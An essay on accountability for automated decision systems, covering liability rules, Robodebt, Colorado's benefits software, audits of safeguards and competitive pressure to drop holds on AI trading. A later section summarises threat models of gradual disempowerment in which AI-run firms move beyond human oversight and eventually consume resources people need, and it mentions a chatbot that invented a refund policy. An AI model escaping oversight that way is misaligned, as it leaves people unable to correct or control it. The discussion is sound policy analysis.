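Some losses aren't financial. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, describes a lawsuit by families who accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of using a faulty AI model to refuse care to elderly patients. A court has let the case proceed. If the families win, they may receive money, but it will be years too late to give a patient the care they missed. An agency that wrongly accuses someone of fraud can at least withdraw the accusation in writing and notify everyone it told.

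People who never learn about an error can't ask for it to be put right. Under the American rules for debit payments, customers can lose all protection for later withdrawals if they don't report the first one within 60 days of the statement that shows it. Such a deadline is reasonable for a bank customer who receives clear statements, but not for a job applicant rejected because software misread a date, since only the employer can see the mistake. An operator that finds such a fault should have to search its records for everyone affected, much as Australia eventually had to repay people charged under Robodebt, its automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

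### Three ways to make operators pay

Under **strict liability**, an operator pays for harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. This helps people who can't prove carelessness because they can't examine the software. Better Markets expects courts to move towards something close to strict liability, especially after a major failure. Its main example is a Canadian tribunal that made Air Canada pay a passenger after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. But the tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, which is ordinary negligence. The UnitedHealth case hasn't yet established any liability. Both cases suggest only that companies can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming their software.

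People still have to notice the harm, show that the system caused it and bring a claim. Several companies may also have contributed to the harm, such as one that trained the model and another that used it. Better Markets points to joint liability, which in its usual form lets the injured person claim the whole sum from any of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

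Under automatic compensation, the operator pays a fixed sum without waiting for a claim. British broadband companies in a scheme set up by the regulator Ofcom already credit customers for each day that a repair is late. A bank could similarly pay £20 for each day that it wrongly freezes an account. Automatic payments reach people who would never complain, so they would give the operator a much stronger reason to improve its software. However, they work only for errors that the operator can find in its own records. They also give the operator a reason not to admit mistakes, so an independent reviewer should decide which freezes were wrong.

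A fixed sum is too much for some people and far too little for others. At £20 a day, the tenant would receive £1,240 for the 62 days without a correct decision. If moving cost £900 and the new flat cost £150 a month more for a year, the loss would be £2,700. The agency should pay the £1,240 at once. Under strict liability, the tenant could claim the other £1,460 without proving that the agency was careless.

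**Compulsory insurance.** Neither remedy helps if the operator has no money. British law on self-driving cars requires a vehicle's insurer to compensate people it injures while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Similar cover for AI agents would let people claim without first working out which company caused the mistake. Insurers could also charge careless operators more.

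Insurers would find premiums hard to set because new systems have little history of claims. Car accidents mostly happen separately, whereas one faulty model could make thousands of firms' agents fail on the same day. An insurer with enough money for ordinary claims might not have enough for that, and would probably limit its cover. Small operators would find the premiums hardest to afford, although they are the most likely to need insurance.

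None of these remedies fully solves cases where nobody did anything wrong, such as that of the tenant refused by 30 landlords' agents. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but each refusal may still have been lawful. The rental site could instead collect 5p on each of two million applications a year and use the £100,000 to pay £1,000 to each of the 100 worst-affected applicants. A crypto exchange could build a similar fund for traders whose winning positions it closes, but in a severe crash it could close so many that the fund ran out within minutes.

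## Giving people a say in the rules the machines follow

Refunding one wrongful penalty does not change the rule that produced it, so the same software can wrongly accuse someone else the next day. People who can't keep up with the decisions could contest the rules instead. Software may apply a rule thousands of times a day, but an agency may change it only a few times a year, which gives people time to read a proposal, argue about it and go to court.

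Examining a rule can be worth the cost even when examining any single claim would not be, as with the advert rankings discussed earlier. Citron (2008) points out in *Technological Due Process* that the three-factor test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* is poorly suited to comparing a large one-off cost with a benefit that builds up over many cases.

### When programmers change the rules

Under American law, an agency deciding one person's case usually owes that person notice and a hearing, while an agency making a general rule usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer them when it issues the final version. Citron argues that automated systems decide cases and make rules without either protection, because programmers alter rules when they turn them into code, and outsiders can't see the result.

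Her main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One refused public health insurance to some patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. The system made hundreds of thousands of mistakes, even though staff reviewed and finalised its decisions. Although newspapers reported the cancer rule, the state took about two years to fix it. In the meantime, staff entered fictitious data to get around the errors.

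Citron argues that such code should go through the public procedure for new rules. A federal appeals court treated an informal policy as a binding rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases, and software follows its code far more consistently. An agency could reply that its programmers were only interpreting existing rules, which often requires less procedure.

Most of Colorado's errors were rules that nobody wanted, so a comment period would have been an odd remedy. People mainly needed to see what the software was doing. State staff had written the rule tables, so Citron thinks the state could not have withheld them as a company's trade secret. A patients' charity that read the tables could have spotted the income limit.

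Claimants went to court instead, and NCLEJ, a legal organisation that worked on the case, says they won a preliminary injunction in late 2004 that required faster processing and better notices. More than twenty years later, Colorado is redesigning the system. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that state agencies will lead development themselves when the current supplier's contract ends in June 2027. Legislation from the Colorado General Assembly requires them to work with counties, front-line workers and "other interested stakeholders", and only the last of these categories could include claimants.

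### Robodebt

Colorado's software did not follow the rules its government had made. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the software worked as the government intended, but the rule it applied was unlawful.

The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and looked for overpaid benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The Department of Human Services averaged each person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. The department used the difference as the basis of a debt, with less human investigation than before, according to Austaxpolicy.

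Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of a year and claimed a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then found a job, stopped claiming and earned A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total. Averaging her income over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported no earnings. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule), the software would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$425 a fortnight. She would receive a demand for A$5,525, although she owed nothing.

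To clear herself, she would need records from years earlier. The scheme in effect moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient, as Townsend, a critic of the scheme, told the legal magazine LSJ.

The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. A later government referred to more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

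### Why winning appeals did not stop it

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister says that from 2016 the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. According to the minister, the government neither appealed nor changed its policy. The minister belonged to a rival party, but the royal commission reached much the same conclusion.

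The department also kept the rulings out of public view by not appealing them. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. Each person who won escaped a debt, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes.

An official who had managed the appeals branch told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. Even if most of the staff had other work, a few could have looked for repeated rulings on income averaging. She also admitted she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

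A court case ended the practice. Deanna Amato brought a test case, the government conceded it, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. That month, 32 months after Carney's first decision, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. AAP puts the settlement at A$1.2 billion, most of which was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

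The royal commission began in August 2022, too late to stop the scheme, but it could investigate what the court case had not needed to establish. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Several of the commission's 57 recommendations are meant to prevent officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. Questions about individual officials took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people the royal commission referred.

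### Opening the rules to the public

An agency can start by publishing its rules and their parameters, such as an income limit or the score at which it opens a fraud case. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends a plain-language rulebook in one fixed place, with a log of changes and advance notice of important ones. Outsiders can then look for rules that conflict with the law. The rulebook becomes useless if the software stops following it, so the agency could also publish the software's decisions for 200 fictional claimants. A fictional claimant who had worked for half the year would have exposed Robodebt's averaging immediately.

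Publishing a bad rule can also make people more willing to accept it. Abiri cites a Chinese survey in which the outward forms of law alone made people more accepting of policies, even online censorship. Abiri's goal is legitimacy, meaning the public's belief that those in power use their power rightfully. An agency can strengthen that belief without improving its rules, so publication needs to come with ways to change them.

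Asking for comments before a change can catch a mistake before it hurts anyone. The Living Library reports that most proposed rules in the United States attract few comments, while a handful attract hundreds of thousands or even millions, some of them written by computers under false names. Agencies should therefore answer each distinct argument once, however many copies arrive. They should also ask for comments before signing a software contract, because asking is pointless if they have already bought the software and can't afford to change it.

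The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting national advocacy bodies in advance. Officials already had legal advice against income averaging, so more information might not have changed their minds. But they could not have ignored the same objection so quietly if they had been required to answer it in public.

The commission also suggested a reference group to tell the government about the experiences of people on income support. Claimants who sit on such a group can influence choices that nobody else would think to question, such as how many years of payslips to demand. Such a group achieves little if members see a design only after officials have settled it, or have to attend unpaid. Members could have the power to delay a change for 30 days while the agency tests it on cases they choose.

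Independent audits find errors that claimants can't see. A Colorado state audit found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications. In Texas, a 2007 audit found that the benefits system got four of six test cases wrong. Auditors need records, and *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) notes that early benefits systems often kept no record of how they reached decisions. An audit is also of little use if the agency chooses what it checks. Robodebt's software would have passed an audit that checked only whether it averaged incomes correctly, even though averaging incomes was itself the problem.

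Abiri's most useful proposal for a case like Robodebt is a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow. It would connect individual appeals to the rule behind them. For example, once five claimants had won on the same ground, the agency could be required to change the rule, appeal against the rulings or publish its reasons for doing neither within 30 days. With that requirement, the agency would have had to respond to Carney's five decisions years before Amato's case. An agency could keep the register empty by dropping a debt whenever someone appealed, so the register should also record dropped debts.

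Abiri warns that organisations can win trust with procedures that lead to very little change. The register makes this easier to detect, since a reader can see whether 40 successful appeals on one point led to any amendment to the rules.

### How institutions resist

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of an institution that built, used or governed AI. Their list, which does not include Robodebt, came from screening 87 candidates found in academic work, news reports and the AI Incident Database. For each dispute, they coded who challenged what, how the institution responded and what happened.

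Their case table shows how often institutions used each kind of resistance. Many used more than one.

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the system | 20 | Britain's prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keeping evidence from challengers | 16 | Idaho said the formula behind its Medicaid budgets was a trade secret |
| Denying responsibility | 15 | Workday said it only supplied hiring software to employers |
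| Denying or playing down harm | 15 | An executive at an eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting challenges | 9 | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not cover it |
| Making small concessions or delaying | At least 5 | Amazon appealed against a fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice |

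Institutions abandoned the system or plan in 16 of the 43 cases, and 16 disputes were ongoing in 2026. These figures can't show how often challenges succeed, because Pi and colleagues looked for well-documented public disputes, which would leave out someone who complained once and gave up.

Pi and colleagues identify five things that helped challengers: harm they could trace to a particular institution, allies and publicity, an alternative the institution could easily adopt, an enforceable law, and a well-chosen framing of the dispute. They argue that having one doesn't make up for lacking another. British students got the exam-grading algorithm withdrawn the same year it was used, partly because teachers' assessments could replace it. Several European regulators fined Clearview, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction. Pi and colleagues inferred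 these factors from the same cases they use them to explain, so the list is more useful as a checklist for challengers than as a way to predict who will win.

When Idaho refused to reveal its formula, the people whose benefits it had cut argued instead that they had been denied a meaningful chance to contest the cuts, which they could do without seeing the formula. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system, but the state still had not finished replacing it by 2026, some 14 years after the dispute began. A register should therefore keep a rule's entry open until its replacement is running.

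### When there is no readable rule

Publishing rules is harder when software has learned from past cases. Its behaviour may depend on millions of numbers, none of which a claimant or her lawyer could interpret.

Sometimes an agency doesn't need a learned model to apply its rules. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its system had "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". But the law already states those rules, so programmers can write them in code that others can check. The agency could limit learned models to tasks such as choosing which files staff should examine first.

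Where a learned model is worth using, people can still debate what it is for, which data it may use and how cautious it should be. Suppose a fraud model flags 1,000 people at a high threshold, 100 of them innocent, and 3,000 at a lower one, 900 of them innocent. People don't need to know how the model calculates its scores to discuss whether catching another 1,200 fraudsters justifies investigating another 800 innocent people.

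For models that follow written instructions, Abiri proposes that a public body adopt the principles openly and that auditors check the model's behaviour against them. The principles would need to be specific enough to check, such as "never infer fraud from averaged income" rather than "treat claimants fairly".

These replies don't fully solve the problem. A model might penalise people who move house often, and auditors would find this only if they thought to compare those people with everyone else. Individual challenges are still needed, partly because they reveal groups that nobody had thought to check.

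### When the software changes every week

If an agency updates its software weekly and allows 60 days for comments, it will have released eight more versions before the comment period on the first one closes. It could update less often, but that would also delay repairs, as Compound's time lock did.

Alternatively, the public could set limits on outcomes in advance and let the agency update the rules freely within them. Suppose an agency issues 2,000 penalties a week, and the limit allows 1% of them to be wrong. Each month, independent reviewers examine a random 300. If a bad update raises the error rate to 10%, they should find about 30 mistakes instead of the usual three, and the agency would have to restore the earlier version. By then, however, it might have wrongly penalised 800 people.

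Alternatively, only large changes could need approval. Before each release, the agency would run the new version on last year's cases. If more than 1% of the results changed, the release would have to wait for comments. The agency should compare the results with those of the last version that went through public approval. If it compared each version only with the one before it, 52 updates that each changed a different 0.5% of results could alter about a quarter of them in a year without approval.

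| | Outcome limits | Approval for large changes |
|---|---|---|
| When people have a say | When they set the limits | Before each large change |
| Effect on weekly updates | None while results stay within the limits | Small ones continue; large ones wait |
| Main weakness | People suffer before the audit finds the fault | Small changes can do serious harm |

A change that cut off 300 cancer patients among 100,000 claimants would alter only 0.3% of results. Any change that ends payments for a whole category of people should therefore need approval, however few they are. Corrections that restore the published rule should take effect at once, with comments taken afterwards, so that people don't wait 60 days for benefits they are already owed.

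Approval would have been the better protection against Robodebt, because averaging changed the results for so many people. An outcome limit would have worked only if reviewers had checked the debts against payslips, since the debts were correct under the department's own method. Outcome limits are more useful for ordinary programming errors like Colorado's, because nobody would know to submit those errors for approval.

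An agency that uses both would still need a public procedure for choosing the limit. At 2,000 penalties a week, a 1% limit allows 1,040 wrongful accusations a year, and a 3% limit allows 3,120.

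## Testing the safeguards and protecting them from competition

Even a strict limit on errors lets some wrongful accusations through, and the people accused then depend on notices, holds and reviewers. An institution may have all of these and still protect very few people. It may also face pressure to drop these safeguards, because rivals without them can work faster and more cheaply.

### Six figures to ask for

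Suppose a benefits agency issued 10,000 fraud penalties last year and starts deducting money 21 days after each one. Its annual report says that 90% of people were satisfied with its appeals process. An outside auditor collects six other figures about the same penalties (all invented):

| What the auditor measures | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who learn in time | Phone a random sample of everyone penalised | 55% knew before the first deduction |
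| Share who challenge | Count the challenges | 5%, or 500 people |
| Time to a hold | Take the median number of days from the penalty | 26 days |
| Reviewer minutes per case | Use the times recorded in the files | 12 minutes |
| Reversal rate, compared with errors nobody challenged | Recheck 500 random unchallenged penalties, and contact the people concerned | Reviewers reversed 60% of challenges; 12% of the unchallenged penalties were wrong |
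| Share of successful challenges that restored the person | Ask the winners three months later | 30%, or 90 of 300 |

The agency describes some of these results more favorably. It says a hold takes three days, counting from the day a challenge arrives, but the typical hold begins five days after the first deduction. The average review time of 12 minutes is also misleading, since reviewers spent 17 minutes on each challenge they granted and four and a half on each one they refused.

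If 12% of the 9,500 unchallenged penalties were wrong, that is 1,140 people. Adding the 300 people who won their challenges brings the total wrongly penalised to about 1,440, not counting anyone whose valid challenge the agency refused. The agency fully restored 90 of them, or about 6%. The other 210 winners got the penalty back but not their bank charges, or still had a missed payment on their credit record. The recheck covered only 500 penalties, so the true share fully restored could be from about 5% to 8%.

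The 90% satisfaction rate is also accurate, but the agency surveyed only the 500 people who had challenged a penalty. It did not survey the 1,140 people who were wrongly penalised and never objected. Of the 200 who replied, 180 were satisfied, and 170 of those had won. At least 80 of the satisfied winners had not got everything back. They may have been relieved to win at all, or may not yet have discovered the damage to their credit record.

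The agency can also use these figures to decide what to fix. If it fully restored everyone who won, it would restore 300 people, or 21% of those it wronged. If instead three times as many wronged people challenged successfully, but it restored only 30% of them, it would restore 270. Doing both would restore 900, or 63%, but would require many more hours of review.

No law or standard sets a pass mark for such a test, and managers can improve almost any single figure without helping anyone. Reviewers can, for example, leave files open to inflate their recorded review time. The auditor should therefore choose the samples and decide beforehand what counts as full restoration. An agency that can run only one check should recheck unchallenged decisions. Rechecking even 100 of them would have put the error rate at roughly 6% to 18%, and the agency could use the same phone calls to ask people when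 they learned of the penalty and why they did not object.

Some institutions can't produce all six figures. For example, a crypto exchange that closes positions in under a second has no hold to measure, so its auditor would look mainly at how many traders it fully compensated after wrongly closing their positions.

### Why slower institutions might lose

An institution that passes a test of its safeguards this year might remove them next year if they cost it business. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen across all of society without any AI system seizing power.

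Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that hand more control to AI, and governments will face similar pressure from rival governments. Oversight may also fail because AI labour could be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They also imagine financial markets moving too quickly for people to take part at all.

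The state might not step in, because a company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying for weaker rules. A state that taxes AI companies to support its citizens also depends less on those citizens, while they come to depend more on it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a more specific story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt software to manage their staff and negotiate their deals. Those that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another and stop using banks run by people, which are too slow. Regulators can no longer follow the transactions. Lawsuits fail because competition law protects against harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they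 depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that humanity needs to survive.

In this story people keep the formal right to sue but lose their cases because the law does not recognise the harm they can prove. This might happen to the tenant whom 30 landlords' agents refused.

Critch also tells a version in which banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. He wants to show that the result doesn't depend on any one company or government, because if one drops out, another can take its place. These are stories, though, and their plausibility depends on how much being cautious puts a company or country at a competitive disadvantage.

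A small example shows how the punishment could work. Two trading venues share £100 million a year in fees. Each can hold unusually large orders from AI agents until their owners confirm them, which costs the venue £5 million a year. If only one venue does this, £20 million of its fees move to the faster one. If neither does, bad trades drive some customers away altogether and total fees fall to £80 million. Each venue then earns, in millions of pounds:

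| | B keeps the hold | B drops the hold |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the hold** | A 45, B 45 | A 25, B 70 |
| **A drops the hold** | A 70, B 25 | A 40, B 40 |

Venues A and B each earn more by dropping the hold, whatever the other does. Both drop it, and each ends up £5 million worse off than if both had kept it. If the bad trades drove nobody away, each venue would earn £50 million without holds, and only the customers would have a reason to want the holds back.

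### What happened to slower exchanges

Stock exchanges have competed over speed for years, so they offer some evidence about whether slower venues lose.

IEX, the American exchange with the speed bump, has lasted a decade, though for most of that time it has handled only a few per cent of American share trading. The New York Stock Exchange gave one of its smaller exchanges the same delay in 2017 and removed it about two years later. A slower venue can evidently survive, but IEX has had help from the rule that protects its better prices, and that rule may soon end. IEX's delay is also far too short to show how customers would react to a wait of several minutes.

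Batch auctions have done better in Europe. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) describes evidence that ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published in April 2026. Between 2022 and 2025, continuous trading on public order books declined, while frequent batch auctions and some other kinds of trading grew. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that business always moves to the fastest venue.

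But these auctions rely on the faster markets. In an earlier review, summarised in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, ESMA found that 99.9% of orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere. The auctions had also grown after the EU capped some trading in *dark pools*, venues that hide orders until they trade, so customers did not choose them on speed alone. Slower venues may do well alongside faster ones but be unable to replace them. Waiting can also reduce the total benefit to traders. In Aldridge's simulation of 20,000 traders, that benefit was 52% higher in a continuous public market than in batch auctions.

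Taiwan's exchange shortened the time between auctions from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, then switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected the switch to make trading more efficient and wanted to show traders more information before they traded. Taiwan had been the only major market to run such auctions throughout the day.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with Korean shares over the same nine months. South Korea had responded to the pandemic in a similar way, so the comparison should remove some of the pandemic's effect. After Taiwan switched to continuous trading, its market makers lost more to traders who acted on outdated prices before the market makers could update them. Trading became more expensive on average, mainly in the busiest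 shares. In the least traded third of the sample, a fall in market makers' other costs and profits offset the extra losses.

This conflicts with the narrower spreads that Citadel Securities reported. The Korean comparison strengthens the academic result for large companies' shares, but Indriawan and colleagues had to estimate what the spread would have been in an auction, which leaves room for error. Smaller companies' shares seem to have fared differently. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 study by Lee, Riccò and Wang found that these shares became easier to trade and their prices became more accurate. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in those shares lost more.

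Total trading in the large shares rose, probably because fast traders were trading against more outdated prices. Exchanges earn money from volume, so Indriawan and colleagues argue that an exchange may prefer continuous trading even when it costs customers more. The case suggests that an operator can have its own reasons to speed up, and that a common rule is needed even for a monopoly. It does not show customers leaving a slow exchange for a faster rival, because Taiwan's trading was concentrated on one exchange.

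American circuit breakers have been more durable because they bind every exchange, so none can win business by staying open. But they also cost the exchanges very little, since the halts of March 2020 stopped trading for an hour in total. Venues would gain much more by lobbying against or breaking a rule that required them to hold thousands of orders every day.

### How far AI agents actually trade

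The reports from 2026 describe agents spreading quickly through office work and slowly through trading. In September, Graham (2026) wrote in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?* that agent features were becoming common in the software financial firms use to organise their work. In late November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that professional traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, though traders have an obvious interest in believing this.

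Trading contests gave firms little reason to hurry. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes one in which eight AI models each received $10,000 in each of four competitions and traded American technology shares for two weeks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall. Given the same instructions, one model traded 158 times and another 1,418 times. At the time, financial firms still generally wanted a person involved when real money was at stake.

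These results don't contradict Kulveit and colleagues, because a firm gives up nothing by keeping people in charge while the agents lose money. Their argument will be tested when agents trade better without a person checking them. Models newer than those in the contest may already do better.

Individual investors have been less cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a growing number of them training agents to trade shares, cryptocurrency and bets on future events. One software engineer used pretend money to test an agent that preferred large, steady companies, and he repeatedly pushed it to take more risk. Trading platforms had also begun to offer their own agents. Convenience and fashion, as well as competition, may weaken safeguards, because they can lead people to hand over decisions even when the machine is no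 better than they are.

### Common rules and customers who want protection

In the two-venue example, a venue gains £25 million by dropping the hold while its rival keeps it. To keep the hold in place at both venues, a regulator must make dropping it cost more than £25 million on average. If the regulator catches only half of violators, the fine must exceed £50 million.

Governments face the same temptation as the venues, which is how Critch's stricter countries lose. One answer is to apply the rule wherever the customers are, as the EU does with its withdrawal button. Suppose customers in countries that require the hold pay 60% of the £100 million in total fees, and a venue that drops the hold can't serve them. If its rival kept the hold, a venue that dropped it would earn 70% of the remaining £40 million, or £28 million, instead of the £45 million it would earn by complying. With these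 figures, the rule works as long as the countries that adopt it account for more than about 36% of fees. A venue could still run a faster service for customers in other countries, who would have no protection.

Customers might also choose the slower venue for themselves. In the table, a venue that keeps the hold alone gets 30% of the fees. If it got more than 45%, it would do better to keep the hold even if its rival dropped it. If it got more than 55%, both venues would keep the hold without any rule. Between 45% and 55%, one venue would serve cautious customers and the other people in a hurry, which might suit everybody.

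British adults said in a survey that they would accept slight delays to keep their payments safe, but customers can reward a careful bank only if they can recognise one. Publishing the six figures for every bank would help, since customers learn so little from a satisfaction rate. This wouldn't help people whom a benefits agency penalises, because they can't take their claim to another agency. It would also work less well if people's share of total spending shrinks, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, because a venue that earns most of its fees from AI-run companies would lose little by annoying everyone else.

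### Keeping rights without keeping up

People may not need to compete with machines. The essay *The Great Bifurcation of Time* argues that fast and slow activity can exist side by side, with AI passing information between them at a pace people can follow. Financial markets already work somewhat like this. Algorithms trade with one another in microseconds, while a saver who checks her pension once a year still owns her shares. Similarly, if an automated company's software makes better deals, its owners should receive the profits even if they are slow to read its reports.

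This is a good reply to the claim that slow people must become poor, but it is less reassuring about influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could grow richer for a time while machines made more of the economic decisions. In Critch's story, even the companies' directors can't tell whether the software is still working for them. A shareholder with a large dividend can afford a lawyer, but the lawyer needs evidence that someone can understand and a court that can act on it. *The Great Bifurcation of Time* itself asks who will control the AI that decides what people see and when, and warns that some people won't be able to afford it.

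The reply also assumes that somebody will enforce people's rights. Suppose a land registry's software wrongly transfers a woman's house to a stranger and repeats the mistake with other homes. She sues, and the judge agrees with her. To prevent more errors, the judge would have to switch off the software, but then nobody in the country could sell a house or get a mortgage, so the judge may leave it running. She may not even win her case if the court's only record of who owned the house also comes from that software.

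Idaho is a milder real case. Nine years after claimants won in court, the state still hadn't finished replacing its benefits formula. Australia could give up income averaging more easily because officials could go back to checking people's payslips.

Her property right is therefore secure only if the court can manage without the software. The registry can help by keeping staff who know how to process transfers by hand. Suppose it handles 5,000 transfers a day and trains 50 clerks who can each process 20, or 1,000 in total. If 15% of transfers are urgent, such as those of families who have already moved out, the clerks can complete all 750 and still process 250 others. At £40,000 a year per clerk, this costs £2 million a year, or £1.60 per transfer. The registry should also keep a daily copy of its records that the software can't alter, so that the court can check who owned the house before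 the mistake.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state could stop wanting to enforce people's rights once machines provide its income and its police. That would be worse than an office being unable to cope with a stoppage. They compare such a state to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments often answer less to citizens who pay little tax. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, which is an argument for establishing rights and independent courts while governments still need their citizens. Fallback clerks would be little help if a government no longer cared about court orders.

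It is uncertain how soon this might matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose measuring it, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. They admit that it is hard to find an outside standard for judging whether a whole economy still serves people. Such a standard does exist for individual decisions, because an auditor can phone people and check whether the decision was right.

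The auditor could also ask the registry to switch off the software for one day each year. While the software is running, anyone cutting the registry's budget would see the clerks as an easy saving. The law should therefore require the registry to keep the clerks, hold the trial every year, and publish how many urgent transfers the clerks completed during it.
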